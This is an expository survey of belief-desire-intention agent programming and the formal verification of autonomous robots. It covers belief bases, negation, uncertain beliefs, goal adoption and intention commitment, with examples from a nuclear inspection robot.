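# Cognitive agents with belief, goal and capability bases, and the verification of autonomous systems

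## Belief-desire-intention agents and formal verification: the background

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using explicit records of its beliefs about the world, the goals it is to achieve (desires) and the plans it has committed to (intentions). Artificial intelligence researchers developed the design in the 1980s for machines that must keep acting while their surroundings change. Engineers have since tried it in robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft. Computer scientists have applied formal verification to BDI agents, using mathematics and logic to establish whether a program meets a stated requirement.

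*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) illustrates what there is to verify in an autonomous system. It uses an AgileX Scout Mini, a small commercial four-wheel-drive robot with a laser scanner, programmed to tour three inspection points and return to its start, both in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a laboratory strewn with cones and barrels. In a real store, radiation, contamination or a weak structure can make the tour dangerous for a person. The robot's navigation software comes from the Robot Operating System, a widely used collection of robot software. It estimates position and plans paths by probabilistic methods, so sensor noise or a wrong position estimate can steer the robot into danger. Benjumea and colleagues added a second program to oversee the navigation software. Its only task is to stop the robot when an obstacle comes within five centimetres.

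This second program is a BDI agent with a single plan, in a language called Gwendolen:

```
+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

Whenever the agent receives the belief "too close", whatever the circumstances, it performs the action "stop moving" and then records the belief "stopped". Java code reads the laser scans and supplies "too close" whenever the shortest measured distance falls below the threshold. The stop order goes to a relay program between the navigation software and the wheels. The relay normally passes velocity commands on unchanged, but after a stop order it sends zeros.

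To guarantee that this robot stops in time, someone would have to show that the scanner detects the obstacle, that the agent reacts to every such report, that the relay gives the agent's order priority over the navigation software's, and that the wheels respond. The inspection robot in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) has a fuller mission. It must visit four waypoints in a fixed order, measure radiation at each, keep out of known hot spots and end the mission early if its battery runs low. Because this robot has to choose between courses of action, a guarantee must also cover its choices.

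### What the terms mean

An autonomous system makes its own decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. Dennis and Fisher, in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, distinguish it from an automatic system, which follows a script, and from an adaptive one, which adjusts continuously to its surroundings. A legged robot that shortens its steps on ice is adaptive. They would call it autonomous only if it could also leave its path to examine something of interest. The boundary is hard to draw in practice, and most working systems divide control between software and people.

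An agent, here, is the part of the system that makes decisions. Neural networks can also act autonomously, and *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) counts them as agents, but the reasons for their actions are often opaque. The paper reserves the term "rational agent" for a program that has explicit reasons for its choices and should be able to explain them. Later work prefers the term "cognitive agent". Such an agent usually sits on top of ordinary control software. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the autopilot flies to the destination, and the agent acts only when the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

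The mental terms used to describe these agents have technical meanings. An agent believes that its battery is low when that statement is in its store of beliefs, whether or not it is true. A desire is a state of affairs the agent has some reason to bring about, and desires may conflict. A goal is a desire the agent has taken up for pursuit, and many authors require an agent's goals to be compatible. A plan is a rule with a trigger (the event that calls for it), a guard (the condition on the agent's beliefs and goals under which it applies) and a body (the steps to take). An intention is a plan the agent has committed to, together with the steps it has still to carry out.

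Suppose the patrolling robot has a plan whose trigger is "battery low", whose guard is "not at the charger" and whose body is "drive to the charger, then dock". While the battery is full, the plan is only a rule in a library. When the battery runs low, the agent adopts the plan as an intention with two steps left. Once the robot reaches the charger, only the docking step remains.

### Where the design came from

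The belief-desire-intention model began as a philosopher's account of human planning. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which then shape a person's further reasoning. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this account into an outline design for a machine. They started from the fact that deliberation takes time. An idealised agent could work out at every instant which available action has the highest expected utility, but while a real agent calculates, the world may change enough to undermine the assumptions behind the calculation.

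Plans ease this difficulty by narrowing what an agent has to think about. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting must work out how to get there, and can ignore options that would make her miss it. She can leave the details open until they matter. Her plans must be fairly stable to be useful, but open to revision because she made them with incomplete information. Theories of commitment deal with how an agent should balance the two. Bratman and colleagues reserved "plan" for what an agent has adopted and put recipes in a "plan library". Programmers now mostly call the recipe a plan and the adopted recipe an intention.

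A working system appeared in the same year as Bratman's book, from the same circle of researchers at SRI International and Stanford. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, described the Procedural Reasoning System and its use on Flakey, a mobile robot. The system chose among ready-made procedures as it went along and settled the details of each only when it reached them, whereas most planners of the time built a complete sequence of actions before starting to move. Georgeff and Lansky imagined the robot as an astronaut's assistant on a space station that, on its way to fetch a wrench, notices a warning light for a faulty jet, deals with the fault, and then goes back for the wrench. The program had a database of beliefs, a set of goals, procedures called "knowledge areas", and a stack of active procedures that served as its intentions.

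Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, used air traffic control to argue that a machine needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Each wind report covers one place at one time, so the system needs beliefs, a picture of the whole that it stores and updates. It also has several objectives at once, perhaps not all achievable, so it needs desires, which are information about those objectives and their priorities. It needs intentions because the wind can shift while the system calculates a landing sequence, or while aircraft are flying it. Recalculating after every change takes time that the system does not have, and following the old sequence regardless risks failure. The system therefore stores its current choice as an intention and reconsiders it only after a significant change. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that this assumes the system can recognise significant changes instantly.

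Their air-traffic system, OASIS, had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several for overall coordination, with up to seventy or eighty running together. In 1995 it was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. They also reported that, in an air-combat simulator, replacing the Fortran rules for pilots' reasoning with plans cut the time needed to change tactics from two months to less than a day.

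*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gave a logic of intention in terms of possible worlds with branching futures. Reasoning in such a logic can take an unlimited amount of time, so the running systems used simple facts, libraries of plans and stacks of intentions instead. A theorem about the logic therefore did not necessarily hold for the programs. Rao (1996) narrowed this gap between theory and programs with AgentSpeak(L), a small language with an operational semantics, which gives exact rules for how each step of a program changes the agent's state. Given such rules, a tool can work out which states a program may reach. Several languages followed the same approach.

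- Jason is an interpreter, written in Java, for an extended version of AgentSpeak.
- 3APL adds rules with which an agent can revise its plans while carrying them out.
- GOAL keeps goals as explicit descriptions of wanted states and selects actions by rules over beliefs and goals.
- CAN, the Conceptual Agent Notation, is a compact formal language that makes precise how a goal survives the failure of a plan.
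- Gwendolen, the language of the Scout Mini's safety agent, builds on Jason, and its designers made it for verification.

### The four stores

Under differing names, these languages draw on four kinds of information. The entries for the robot below are illustrations.

| Store | What it holds | Example for an inspection robot | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief base | Statements the agent takes to be true | "At waypoint 3"; "battery low" | Belief set, database |
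| Goal base | States to bring about or tasks to carry out | "Radiation measured at waypoint 4" | Desires, objectives |
| Capability base | Things the agent can do, with their conditions and expected effects | "Measure radiation", available when the robot stands still | Actions, functions |
| Plan library | Rules for responding to events and pursuing goals | "If the battery is low, go to the charger" | Procedures, knowledge areas, recipes |

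The names of the four stores vary, but a bigger difficulty is that not every language keeps them separate. Authors who write about "actions" often leave the conditions and effects to the software that carries them out. In AgentSpeak and related languages, a goal typically exists as an event that triggers a plan and as a step inside an intention, with no separate list of goals. The Scout Mini's safety agent has no explicit goal. Its programmers intended it to keep clear of obstacles, and the requirement states that purpose, but the program contains only the reaction that serves it.

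### Testing, model checking and proof

Dennis and Fisher distinguish verification, which checks whether a system matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the real-world need. A robot can pass verification and still fail validation. Benjumea and colleagues point out, for example, that a robot that stops exactly as required may be unsafe because it has stopped beside a hazard. They checked their robot with three methods, each of which covers something the others miss.

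Testing means running the system and observing what it does. In the laboratory, obstacles were shifted from their mapped positions, some while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. In simulation, the agent intervened so often that the navigation software had to be retuned, a problem that could not have been found from the agent's code alone. Tests can involve real sensors and wheels, but they cover only the runs that were tried.

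Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a system for a run that breaks a requirement, and returns that run as a counterexample if it finds one. Traditional model checkers examine a separate description of the system, but Agent Java PathFinder, the tool used here, examines the agent program itself. It cannot examine the agent's physical surroundings, such as a nuclear store, so it needs an environment model that specifies which percepts (pieces of symbolic information from the sensors) may reach the agent. The result holds only for that modelled environment, and the search is feasible only if the number of states is small enough.

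A proof derives the requirement from a description of the system by logical steps, so it can cover infinitely many cases at once. In the mathematical version of the relay program, a velocity command is three whole numbers of any size, so no search could list every command. Benjumea and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover, to show that the relay sends zeros whenever a stop request is in force and otherwise passes on any command unchanged. The proof applies to their Dafny version of the relay, but the robot runs a Python version, and whether the two match depends on the programmers' care.

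### "Always" and "eventually"

Requirements on a running system concern sequences of states, and temporal logic has operators for them. "Always p", written □p or G p, holds at a state if p is true there and at every later state. "Eventually p", written ◇p or F p, holds if p is true there or at some later state. The requirement on the safety agent becomes

□(B too_close → ◇ B stopped)

where B means "the agent believes" and the arrow means "if … then". In words: at every moment, if the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, then now or later it believes it has stopped. Here is a run of five states, the last of which repeats for ever.

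| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B too_close | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B stopped | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| ◇ B stopped | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| □ B stopped | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The requirement holds on this run, because "eventually stopped" is true in every state where "too close" is true. It would fail on a run in which "too close" appeared and "stopped" never followed. It would still hold if "stopped" came a million states later, although the engineers' wording requires the robot to stop "immediately". Agent Java PathFinder does not support explicit timing, so Benjumea and colleagues used "eventually" instead and describe this as a limitation.

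The operators also distinguish two kinds of requirement. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a test refutes it if the bad thing happens even once. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite test can refute it, because the good thing might still happen later, but a model checker can refute it by finding a loop that the agent could repeat forever without the good thing happening.

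A successful check covers only the situations that the environment model contains, and an "if … then" formula is also true when its "if" part never occurs. Benjumea and colleagues print a code snippet from their verification environment that generates the percept "stopped" at random but has no line that generates "too close". If the full environment did not generate "too close" either, the property held trivially and the check did not test the plan.

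### Checking why an agent acts

Engineers used to ask what a program does and when. For software that makes its own decisions, Fisher and colleagues also ask why it chooses one action over another, and they argue that formal verification can answer this for belief-desire-intention agents. Beliefs, goals and intentions are stored as data in the program, so a logical formula can refer to them. For example, a model checker can look for violations of the requirement that an agent never intends anything it believes will lead to a bad outcome. The search is feasible because the agent seldom handles raw measurements. It is usually told whether a threshold has been reached, so its choices form a space of discrete states rather than a continuum.

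The guarantee deliberately covers the agent's choices, not their effects. Fisher and colleagues verified that a robot searching earthquake rubble believes it can leave an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The robot may satisfy this property and still leave behind a survivor buried too deep for its sensors. The researchers argue that no one can prove what an action will bring about, because no model of the real world is exact. They also appeal to how we judge people. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas an agent's intentions can be inspected. An investigator could therefore tell whether a robot misjudged a danger or recognised it and went ahead.

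That helps anyone who has to find a fault or assign responsibility, but it doesn't help the person under the rubble. Fisher and colleagues accept that whether an agent chooses correctly given its beliefs is separate from whether those beliefs are accurate, and their method addresses the choices. More than a decade later, in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) still credit BDI designs with making the reasons for autonomous choices explicit, but they also call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved. They see a trade-off between symbolic programs, which are often easier to inspect and verify, and learned ones, which typically scale better.

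The Scout Mini's single plan ends by recording "stopped" immediately after it sends the stop order, without waiting for any measurement of the wheels. The agent would therefore believe the robot had stopped, and satisfy the formula, even if the robot were still rolling.

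## The belief base: what the agent takes to be true

An agent treats a belief as true from when it is added to the belief base until it is deleted, so the Scout Mini's agent can be wrong about having stopped. Verifying an agent's choices therefore requires knowing the rules for adding, finding and deleting beliefs.

### Facts, rules and queries

A belief base usually holds facts, which are statements about named things, and the agent also has rules that derive further statements from them. The rules follow the logic programming language Prolog: each has one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. An inspection robot might have these five facts and two rules, where a capital letter marks a variable:

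```
at(w3).  path_clear.  visited(w1).  visited(w2).  hot(w4).

skip(W) :- hot(W).
skip(W) :- visited(W).
```

Under the rules, the robot should skip a waypoint if it is a radiation hot spot or if the robot has already been there. Suppose a plan's guard contains the query `skip(w4)`. The store doesn't contain that fact, so the interpreter looks for a rule whose conclusion matches. The first rule matches with W set to w4, and its condition becomes `hot(w4)`. That fact is in the store, so the query succeeds. The query `skip(w3)` fails because the store contains neither `hot(w3)` nor `visited(w3)`. A query can contain a variable. For example, `skip(X)` succeeds with X = w4, and the plan can use that value in later steps.

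In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) built this procedure into a toolkit for implementing BDI languages, including Gwendolen. They write *ag* ⊨ *g* when the guard *g* follows logically from the state of the agent *ag*. A guard lists statements the agent must hold and statements it must not hold, and these can include messages it has sent. Their model checker uses the same procedure to evaluate "the agent believes" in a property, so the phrase means the same thing there as in the program.

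The interpreter derives `skip(w4)` at each query and does not store it. If `hot(w4)` disappears, `skip(w4)` no longer follows from the base and does not need to be deleted. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) describes the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA), a simplified relative of Jason's agents. Instead of waiting for a query, LISA applies its rules in every reasoning cycle until the conclusions are stable.

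Facts and rules of this kind cannot express that either waypoint 4 or waypoint 5 is hot when the robot does not know which. One remedy is epistemic logic, which represents uncertainty as a set of situations, any of which might be the real one. Vezina and Esfandiari (2022) added such reasoning to Jason in *Epistemic Reasoning in Jason*.

### Labels for the source of a belief

Jason labels every belief with at least one source, and its documentation lists three kinds. The label `percept` marks a belief from the sensors, and `self` marks a "mental note" that the agent made while carrying out a plan. A belief received in a message is labelled with the name of the agent that sent it. JaKtA, a BDI framework for the Kotlin programming language, also labels beliefs by source.

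A query matches a stored belief if the belief has every label in the query. Suppose an operator's console sent the robot a message that waypoint 4 is hot. The query `hot(w4)` succeeds, but `hot(w4)[source(percept)]` fails because no sensor has reported it. A programmer can therefore let the robot avoid a place based on a message alone, but require a sensor reading before it records the place as contaminated.

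### A perception update, worked through

The labels also determine what a new round of sensing may delete. If *B* is the belief base and *P* the set of current percepts, Dennis and colleagues' rule for the new base is

*B*′ = (*B* ∪ *P*) \ {*b* in *B* : *b* came from perception and *b* is not in *P*}

The update adds everything the sensors now report to the belief base and removes whatever they reported earlier but no longer report. Suppose that two of the robot's five beliefs came from sensors, and that the new percepts are `at(w3)`, `obstacle_ahead` and `battery_low`.

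| Belief | Source | Before | In the new percepts | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `at(w3)` | percept | yes | yes | yes |
| `path_clear` | percept | yes | no | no |
| `visited(w1)` | self | yes | no | yes |
| `visited(w2)` | self | yes | no | yes |
| `hot(w4)` | operator | yes | no | yes |
| `obstacle_ahead` | percept | no | yes | yes |
| `battery_low` | percept | no | yes | yes |

The base had five beliefs, gained two and lost one, so it now has six. The notes and the operator's message remain in the base although no sensor confirms them.

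Changes in belief can trigger plans, and the exact rule affects which plans start and how often. One version in the toolkit creates an event for each belief gained or lost, which makes three events in this example. Another creates an event for every current percept, including the unchanged `at(w3)`. With the second version, a plan triggered by "too close" would start again in every cycle while the obstacle stayed there, instead of starting only once. In LISA the events are the beliefs in the new base that were not in the old one, so the loss of `path_clear` triggers nothing and the programmer has to rely on `obstacle_ahead`.

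### Not believing, and believing not

An agent that lacks the belief `hot(w4)` may have measured waypoint 4 and found it safe, or it may know nothing about the waypoint. Agent languages distinguish these cases with two kinds of negation. In Jason, the strong negation `~hot(w4)` means that the agent believes the waypoint is not hot, while the weak negation `not hot(w4)` means only that the agent cannot derive `hot(w4)`. Teaching slides from the University of Liverpool define both by what the agent can prove from its beliefs, which gives the following results.

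| What the base contains | `hot(w4)` | `~hot(w4)` | `not hot(w4)` | `not ~hot(w4)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hot(w4)` | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| `~hot(w4)` | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| Neither | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Both | holds | holds | fails | fails |

Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the agent cannot derive counts as false. The row "neither" then merges with the row for `~hot(w4)`, so not knowing whether `w4` is hot looks the same as knowing that it is safe. The assumption suits a railway timetable, where an unlisted train does not run, but not a store of sensor reports, which is rarely complete. *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added strong negation to logic programming because programs without it could not deal directly with incomplete information.

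Here are two versions of a plan for visiting a waypoint, which differ only in the guard:

```
+!visit(W) : not hot(W) <- drive(W).
+!visit(W) : ~hot(W)    <- drive(W).
```

Suppose the robot's own detector reports from a distance that waypoint 4 is hot, then loses power. The next perception update finds no such percept and deletes `hot(w4)`. The guard `not hot(w4)` now holds, so the robot with the first version drives into the radiation. With the second version, it stays out because it has received no report that the waypoint is safe.

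Model checking might not expose the mistake. The first version satisfies the requirement "the agent never drives to a waypoint that it believes is hot" even in this case, because the agent no longer believes that waypoint 4 is hot when it sets off. Checking the requirement "the agent drives to a waypoint only if it believes that the waypoint is not hot" would expose the fault. Whoever writes the property has to choose between the two negations, just as the programmer does.

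Strong negation is sometimes the less safe choice. A plan that stops the robot should have the guard `not path_clear`, so that the robot also stops when its camera provides no information. With `~path_clear`, it would keep driving until it received a report of an obstruction. In general, an agent should require evidence of safety before doing anything dangerous, and take protective action whenever that evidence is missing. The Scout Mini's plan reacts to the belief "too close", and nothing in the plan distinguishes a clear path from a scanner that has stopped reporting.

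The cautious robot also needs a source of evidence that a waypoint is safe. If the sensor software reports only hot spots and never supplies `~hot(W)`, the robot will not visit any waypoint.

The closed-world assumption does work for records the agent keeps itself. In one of Dennis and colleagues' example programs, agents share out tasks by asking for proposals. An agent accepts a proposal if it believes it cannot do the task itself (strong negation) and has no record of already awarding the task (weak negation). The same plan sends the award and then records it, so a missing record is good evidence that the agent has not awarded the task.

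### Contradictory and outdated beliefs

The row "both" in the table can occur in practice. Jason's developers warn that it does not check beliefs for consistency, and that its method for revising beliefs does nothing unless the programmer replaces it. If the operator reports `hot(w4)` and a sensor reports `~hot(w4)`, the agent holds both. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, but an interpreter of this kind derives only what its facts and rules produce, so the contradiction does not spread to unrelated beliefs. However, a plan for hot waypoints and a plan for safe ones may both apply. By default, Dennis and colleagues' toolkit takes the first applicable plan in the list, so whether the robot enters could depend on the order in which the programmer wrote the plans. Their rule for a belief added by a plan requires consistency with the base, but their perception rules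 do not.

Source labels help here because a programmer can let measurements override messages, but they do not show whether a belief is out of date. The operator's `hot(w4)` stays in the base after a crew has cleaned the waypoint, until a plan deletes it. A Jason version of the Scout Mini's agent would store "stopped" as a mental note and keep it after the robot drove off again, unless a plan removed it.

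Percepts have the opposite weakness, since a single missed reading removes them. Izzo and colleagues give the example of a message that a task is complete. The responsible software may send it only once, and LISA drops it when it does not arrive again. A plan can copy such a message into a note, but the note then does not expire.

### Degrees of belief and what they cost

An ordinary belief base does not record how certain each belief is. If the sensor software adds `hot(w4)` whenever its estimate exceeds 50%, the agent treats 51% and 99% alike. Jason lets programmers add labels to beliefs, and an example from a course at the Czech Technical University labels a belief with a certainty of 0.7. The interpreter does not use that number itself, so the programmer must write the code that does.

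Bauters, McAreavey and colleagues (2017), in *Managing Different Sources of Uncertainty in a BDI Framework*, built degrees into the belief base itself. They start from possible worlds, each of which settles every basic statement as true or false. Three statements *a*, *b* and *c* give eight worlds. Every world has a weight, initially zero, and a report of strength *m* adds *m* to each world in which the report is true. After a report of *a* with strength 3 and a report of *c* with strength 2, the weights are:

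| | *c* true | *c* false |
|---|---|---|
| *a* true | 5 | 3 |
| *a* false | 2 | 0 |

Each cell stands for two worlds, one with *b* true and one with *b* false. The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds of highest weight, here *a* and *c*, and has no opinion about *b*. The order of the reports makes no difference. The drawback is the number of weights required, which exceeds a billion for thirty statements.

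Grouping worlds of equal weight saves space. In the example, three weighted formulas replace eight worlds: "*a* and *c*" (weight 5), "*a* and not *c*" (weight 3), and "*c* and not *a*" (weight 2). Finding the weight of an arbitrary formula is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Under the revision rule of Bauters and colleagues, a single report can more than double the number of formulas, although they describe the growth as polynomial. Ten unrelated statements, reported one after another, produce 1,023 formulas, almost as many as the 1,024 worlds.

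Their practical version accepts only reports of single statements or their negations, and stores the total weight for and against each statement. In their example, one statement receives weights of 4 and 1 in favour and 4 against, so the agent narrowly believes it. Another receives 2 on each side, so the agent stays undecided. This handles contradictory reports far better than a plain belief base. An update takes one addition and a binary search, which needs about ten comparisons for a thousand statements. Queries are similarly fast if the guards keep to a restricted form. However, the agent cannot accept a report such as "waypoint 4 or waypoint 5 is hot", because it combines two statements.

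They also give a version with probabilities, which is fast because it treats all statements as independent. This assumption is doubtful for radiation at neighbouring waypoints. A new report replaces the old probability, so earlier evidence is lost. The agent believes any statement that is more likely than not, so a guard that requires "*a* and *c*" can fail even though the agent believes both *a* and *c*. For example, if *a* has probability 0.6 and *c* has probability 0.7, the probability of "*a* and *c*" is only 0.42.

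Bauters and colleagues tested their system on a simulated robot that collects treasure and must reach a pick-up point before its battery runs out. Its guards compare strengths of belief, so it goes first to the more promising of two sites. It then has no information on whether the battery would last for a detour to the other site, so a guard that uses weak negation, "not sufficient battery", holds and the robot heads for the pick-up point. This single scenario shows that the reasoning works as intended. They report no timings and rely on their complexity proofs for speed.

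In *Extending BDI Agents to Model and Reason with Uncertainty* (2018), Scannell implemented an AgentSpeak interpreter based on Bauters and colleagues' theory and reviewed alternatives to it. Graded BDI attaches degrees to desires and intentions as well as beliefs, but Scannell considers its logic too complex to implement easily. Another team combined BDI agents with partially observable Markov decision processes, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. The hybrid outperformed either method alone but still required the Markov model's heavy computation. In *Probabilistic Agent Programs*, an earlier framework with uncertain beliefs, the computation required grows only polynomially with the amount of stored data.

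Richer beliefs also make verification harder, because a model checker has to search more states. Five statements that are each either present or absent allow 32 belief bases. With strong negation and no consistency check, each statement has the four possibilities in the table above, which allows 1,024 belief bases, or 243 if contradictions are ruled out. Bauters and colleagues' weights have no upper limit, since every repetition of a report adds to the total, so an exhaustive search would need a cap on the weights or on the number of reports.

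## The goal base and intentions: what the agent wants and what it is committed to

A robot may believe it has not measured the radiation at waypoint 4, but it has no reason to drive there unless it also wants the measurement. Agent languages represent these goals in different ways.

### Kinds of goal

*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) defines a goal as a representation of courses of events that the agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. This effort distinguishes a goal from a mere specification, such as the requirement that the Scout Mini's agent keep clear of obstacles. Temporal logic describes courses of events, so each common kind of goal can be written as a temporal logic formula.

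| Kind of goal | Example for the inspection robot | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Have waypoint 4 measured | ◇ measured |
| Test (or query) | Find out whether waypoint 4 is hot | ◇(B hot ∨ B ¬hot) |
| Maintenance | Keep the battery above 20% | □ charged |
| Performance | Send a status report | ◇ done(send_report) |

Achievement, test and maintenance goals are declarative because they describe states, while a performance goal is procedural because it names something to do. The difference matters when an action does not have its usual effect. If the detector runs but returns no reading, a robot with the procedural goal "run the detector" has finished, while one with the declarative goal "waypoint 4 measured" still has work to do and can try another way.

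The formula □ charged is strict, because a single dip below 20% violates it permanently. Many agents instead have a reactive maintenance goal, □(¬charged → ◇ charged), and restore the condition only after it fails. In an example from *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012), a robot refuels once its fuel drops below a threshold. An agent with a proactive maintenance goal must predict the effects of its actions so that it can act earlier, for example by refusing a trip that would take the fuel below the threshold.

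An agent can adopt a goal without pursuing it immediately. In the life cycle that van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe, a new goal starts suspended and becomes active when the agent begins to make plans for it. The agent may suspend the goal again if something more urgent comes up, and drops it once it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant.

### Adopting and dropping goals in GOAL

In early agent languages, a "goal" or "intention" was a structure built from actions, much like a plan. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, introduced the language GOAL to give programs goals that describe states. A GOAL agent has a mental state ⟨Σ, Γ⟩, where Σ is the belief base and Γ the goal base. Both contain formulas of the same logic, under four conditions:

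- The beliefs in Σ are consistent.
- No goal in Γ follows from Σ.
- Each goal is consistent taken by itself.
- Anything that follows from a single goal is also a goal, as long as it is consistent and does not follow from Σ.

Two special actions change the goal base directly:

adopt(φ): Γ′ = Γ ∪ {φ′ : φ′ follows from φ but not from Σ}

drop(φ): Γ′ = Γ \ {ψ : φ follows from ψ}

The agent can perform adopt(φ) only if φ is consistent and does not follow from its beliefs. Let *p* be "waypoint 3 measured" and *q* be "waypoint 4 measured", and suppose the robot believes neither. The table tracks three formulas. Weaker consequences such as "*p* or *q*" also enter the goal base.

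| Action | *p* a goal? | *q* a goal? | "*p* and *q*" a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | no | no | no |
| adopt(*p* and *q*) | yes | yes | yes |
| drop(*p*) | no | yes | no |

Adopting "*p* and *q*" also makes *p* and *q* separate goals, because each follows from it. Dropping *p* must also remove "*p* and *q*", since otherwise the fourth condition would make *p* a goal again. The goal *q* stays because *p* does not follow from it. By the same rule, drop(true) empties the goal base, because "true" follows from everything, and drop(false) removes nothing.

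If the robot had believed *p* at the start, adopt(*p* and *q*) would have added "*p* and *q*" and *q*, but not *p*, and the robot could not have performed adopt(*p*). GOAL's goals are achievement goals, and by default an agent drops one exactly when it believes it has achieved it. If it adopted a goal it already believed achieved, it would have to drop it immediately. Because the rule depends on belief, an agent that wrongly believed its robot had stopped could not adopt the goal of stopping it. The goal base also cannot hold "keep the battery charged" while the agent believes the battery is charged, so a maintenance goal needs some other representation.

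When the agent comes to believe *p*, *p* leaves the goal base. If the agent later stops believing *p* while "*p* and *q*" is still a goal, the fourth condition requires *p* to be a goal again. But the rule for updating the mental state after an ordinary action only removes goals, so it cannot restore *p*.

An agent with the goals *p* and *q* does not automatically have the goal "*p* and *q*", which would require both to be true at once. De Boer and colleagues give the example of wanting to be at home and wanting to be at the movies.

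### Goals read off the intentions

The toolkit of Dennis and colleagues has no goal base and derives an agent's goals from its intentions whenever a guard or a property refers to a goal. It has rules for achievement, performance and test goals, but the version they describe did not support maintenance goals.

An intention in this toolkit is a stack of rows. Each row has a step to carry out, the event that led to it, a guard, and the values of any variables. Their example is an intention to clean a room, where `+!g` means committing to the goal `g`:

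| Event | Step | Guard | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+!clean()` | `+!goto(Room)` | `dirty(Room)` | Room = room1 |
| `+!clean()` | `+!vacuum(Room)` | none | Room = room1 |

The agent works from the top. If it believes that room 1 is dirty, it commits to going there, and a plan for `goto` then replaces the top row with three new ones:

| Event | Step | Guard | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+!goto(Room)` | `+!planRoute(Room, Route)` | none | Room = room1 |
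| `+!goto(Room)` | `+!follow(Route)` | none | Room = room1 |
| `+!goto(Room)` | `+!enter(Room)` | none | Room = room1 |
| `+!clean()` | `+!vacuum(Room)` | none | Room = room1 |

The event column now shows two goals, going to room 1 and cleaning, and vacuuming stays at the bottom of the stack until the robot has entered the room. A plan can also rewrite a stack the agent has already built. If the agent is about to carry out the steps in the first table but believes that room 1 is not dirty, one plan in the example replaces both rows with the goal of finding a dirty room.

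*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) uses "intentions" for the goals an agent is actively pursuing, whereas the stack above also contains the means of achieving them. The two designs are close enough that Dennis and colleagues could run GOAL programs in their toolkit. They recovered Γ from the intentions after changing the method to return only achievement goals.

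### How long to keep an intention

Bratman argued that plans must be fairly stable and still open to revision. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned this into logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal:

P-GOAL φ = CHOOSE(LATER φ) ∧ BEL ¬φ ∧ BEFORE(BEL φ ∨ BEL □¬φ, ¬CHOOSE(LATER φ))

An agent has a persistent goal φ when it has chosen that φ will be true later, believes that φ is false now, and will not give up this choice until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing it was about to do it, which rules out doing it by accident.

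In their 1991 logic, Rao and Georgeff instead treated intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire. Each possible world is a tree with one past and many futures, whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. An agent that is unsure of the facts has several of these trees, called its belief worlds. Cutting a belief world down to the futures the agent wants gives a goal world, and cutting that down to the futures it commits to gives an intention world. The agent believes what is true in all its belief worlds, wants what is true in all its goal worlds, and intends what is true in all its intention worlds.

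Write A◇φ for "φ eventually comes true on every branch" and E◇φ for "on at least one branch". Rao and Georgeff defined three kinds of agent by how long each keeps the intention that A◇φ:

- A blindly committed agent keeps it until BEL φ.
- A single-minded agent keeps it until BEL φ or ¬BEL E◇φ.
- An open-minded agent keeps it until BEL φ or ¬GOAL E◇φ.

For a robot that intends to measure waypoint 4, the definitions work out as follows.

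| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot believes it has taken the measurement | may drop | may drop | may drop |
| It comes to believe that rubble has sealed off the waypoint for good | must keep | may drop | may drop |
| The operator cancels the goal, though the waypoint is still reachable | must keep | must keep | may drop |

The open-minded robot may give up in the second case because the logic only allows an agent to have goals it believes are achievable. GOAL agents are blindly committed by default, but a programmer can override this with the drop action.

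Rao and Georgeff proved that a blindly committed agent inevitably comes to believe that it has achieved what it intends. The result depends on their assumption that no agent keeps an intention forever, because a blindly committed agent can drop an intention only by coming to believe that it has succeeded. If the agent's beliefs are also true, it does succeed. Rao and Georgeff concede that the proof does not use the axiom that agents act on their intentions, so the result holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally. They therefore added a theorem about single-minded agents that perform only intended actions and do not lose their beliefs about the outcome along the way. They consider the condition on beliefs reasonable "in a world free of surprises", but most places that need an inspection robot are not free of surprises.

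### Intending the filling without the pain

Someone who goes to the dentist for a filling, certain that it will hurt, does not intend the pain. A logic of intention should distinguish intended results from expected side effects, because agents keep working towards what they intend. If a robot intended to drain its battery merely because driving drains it, it would have a reason to avoid the charger.

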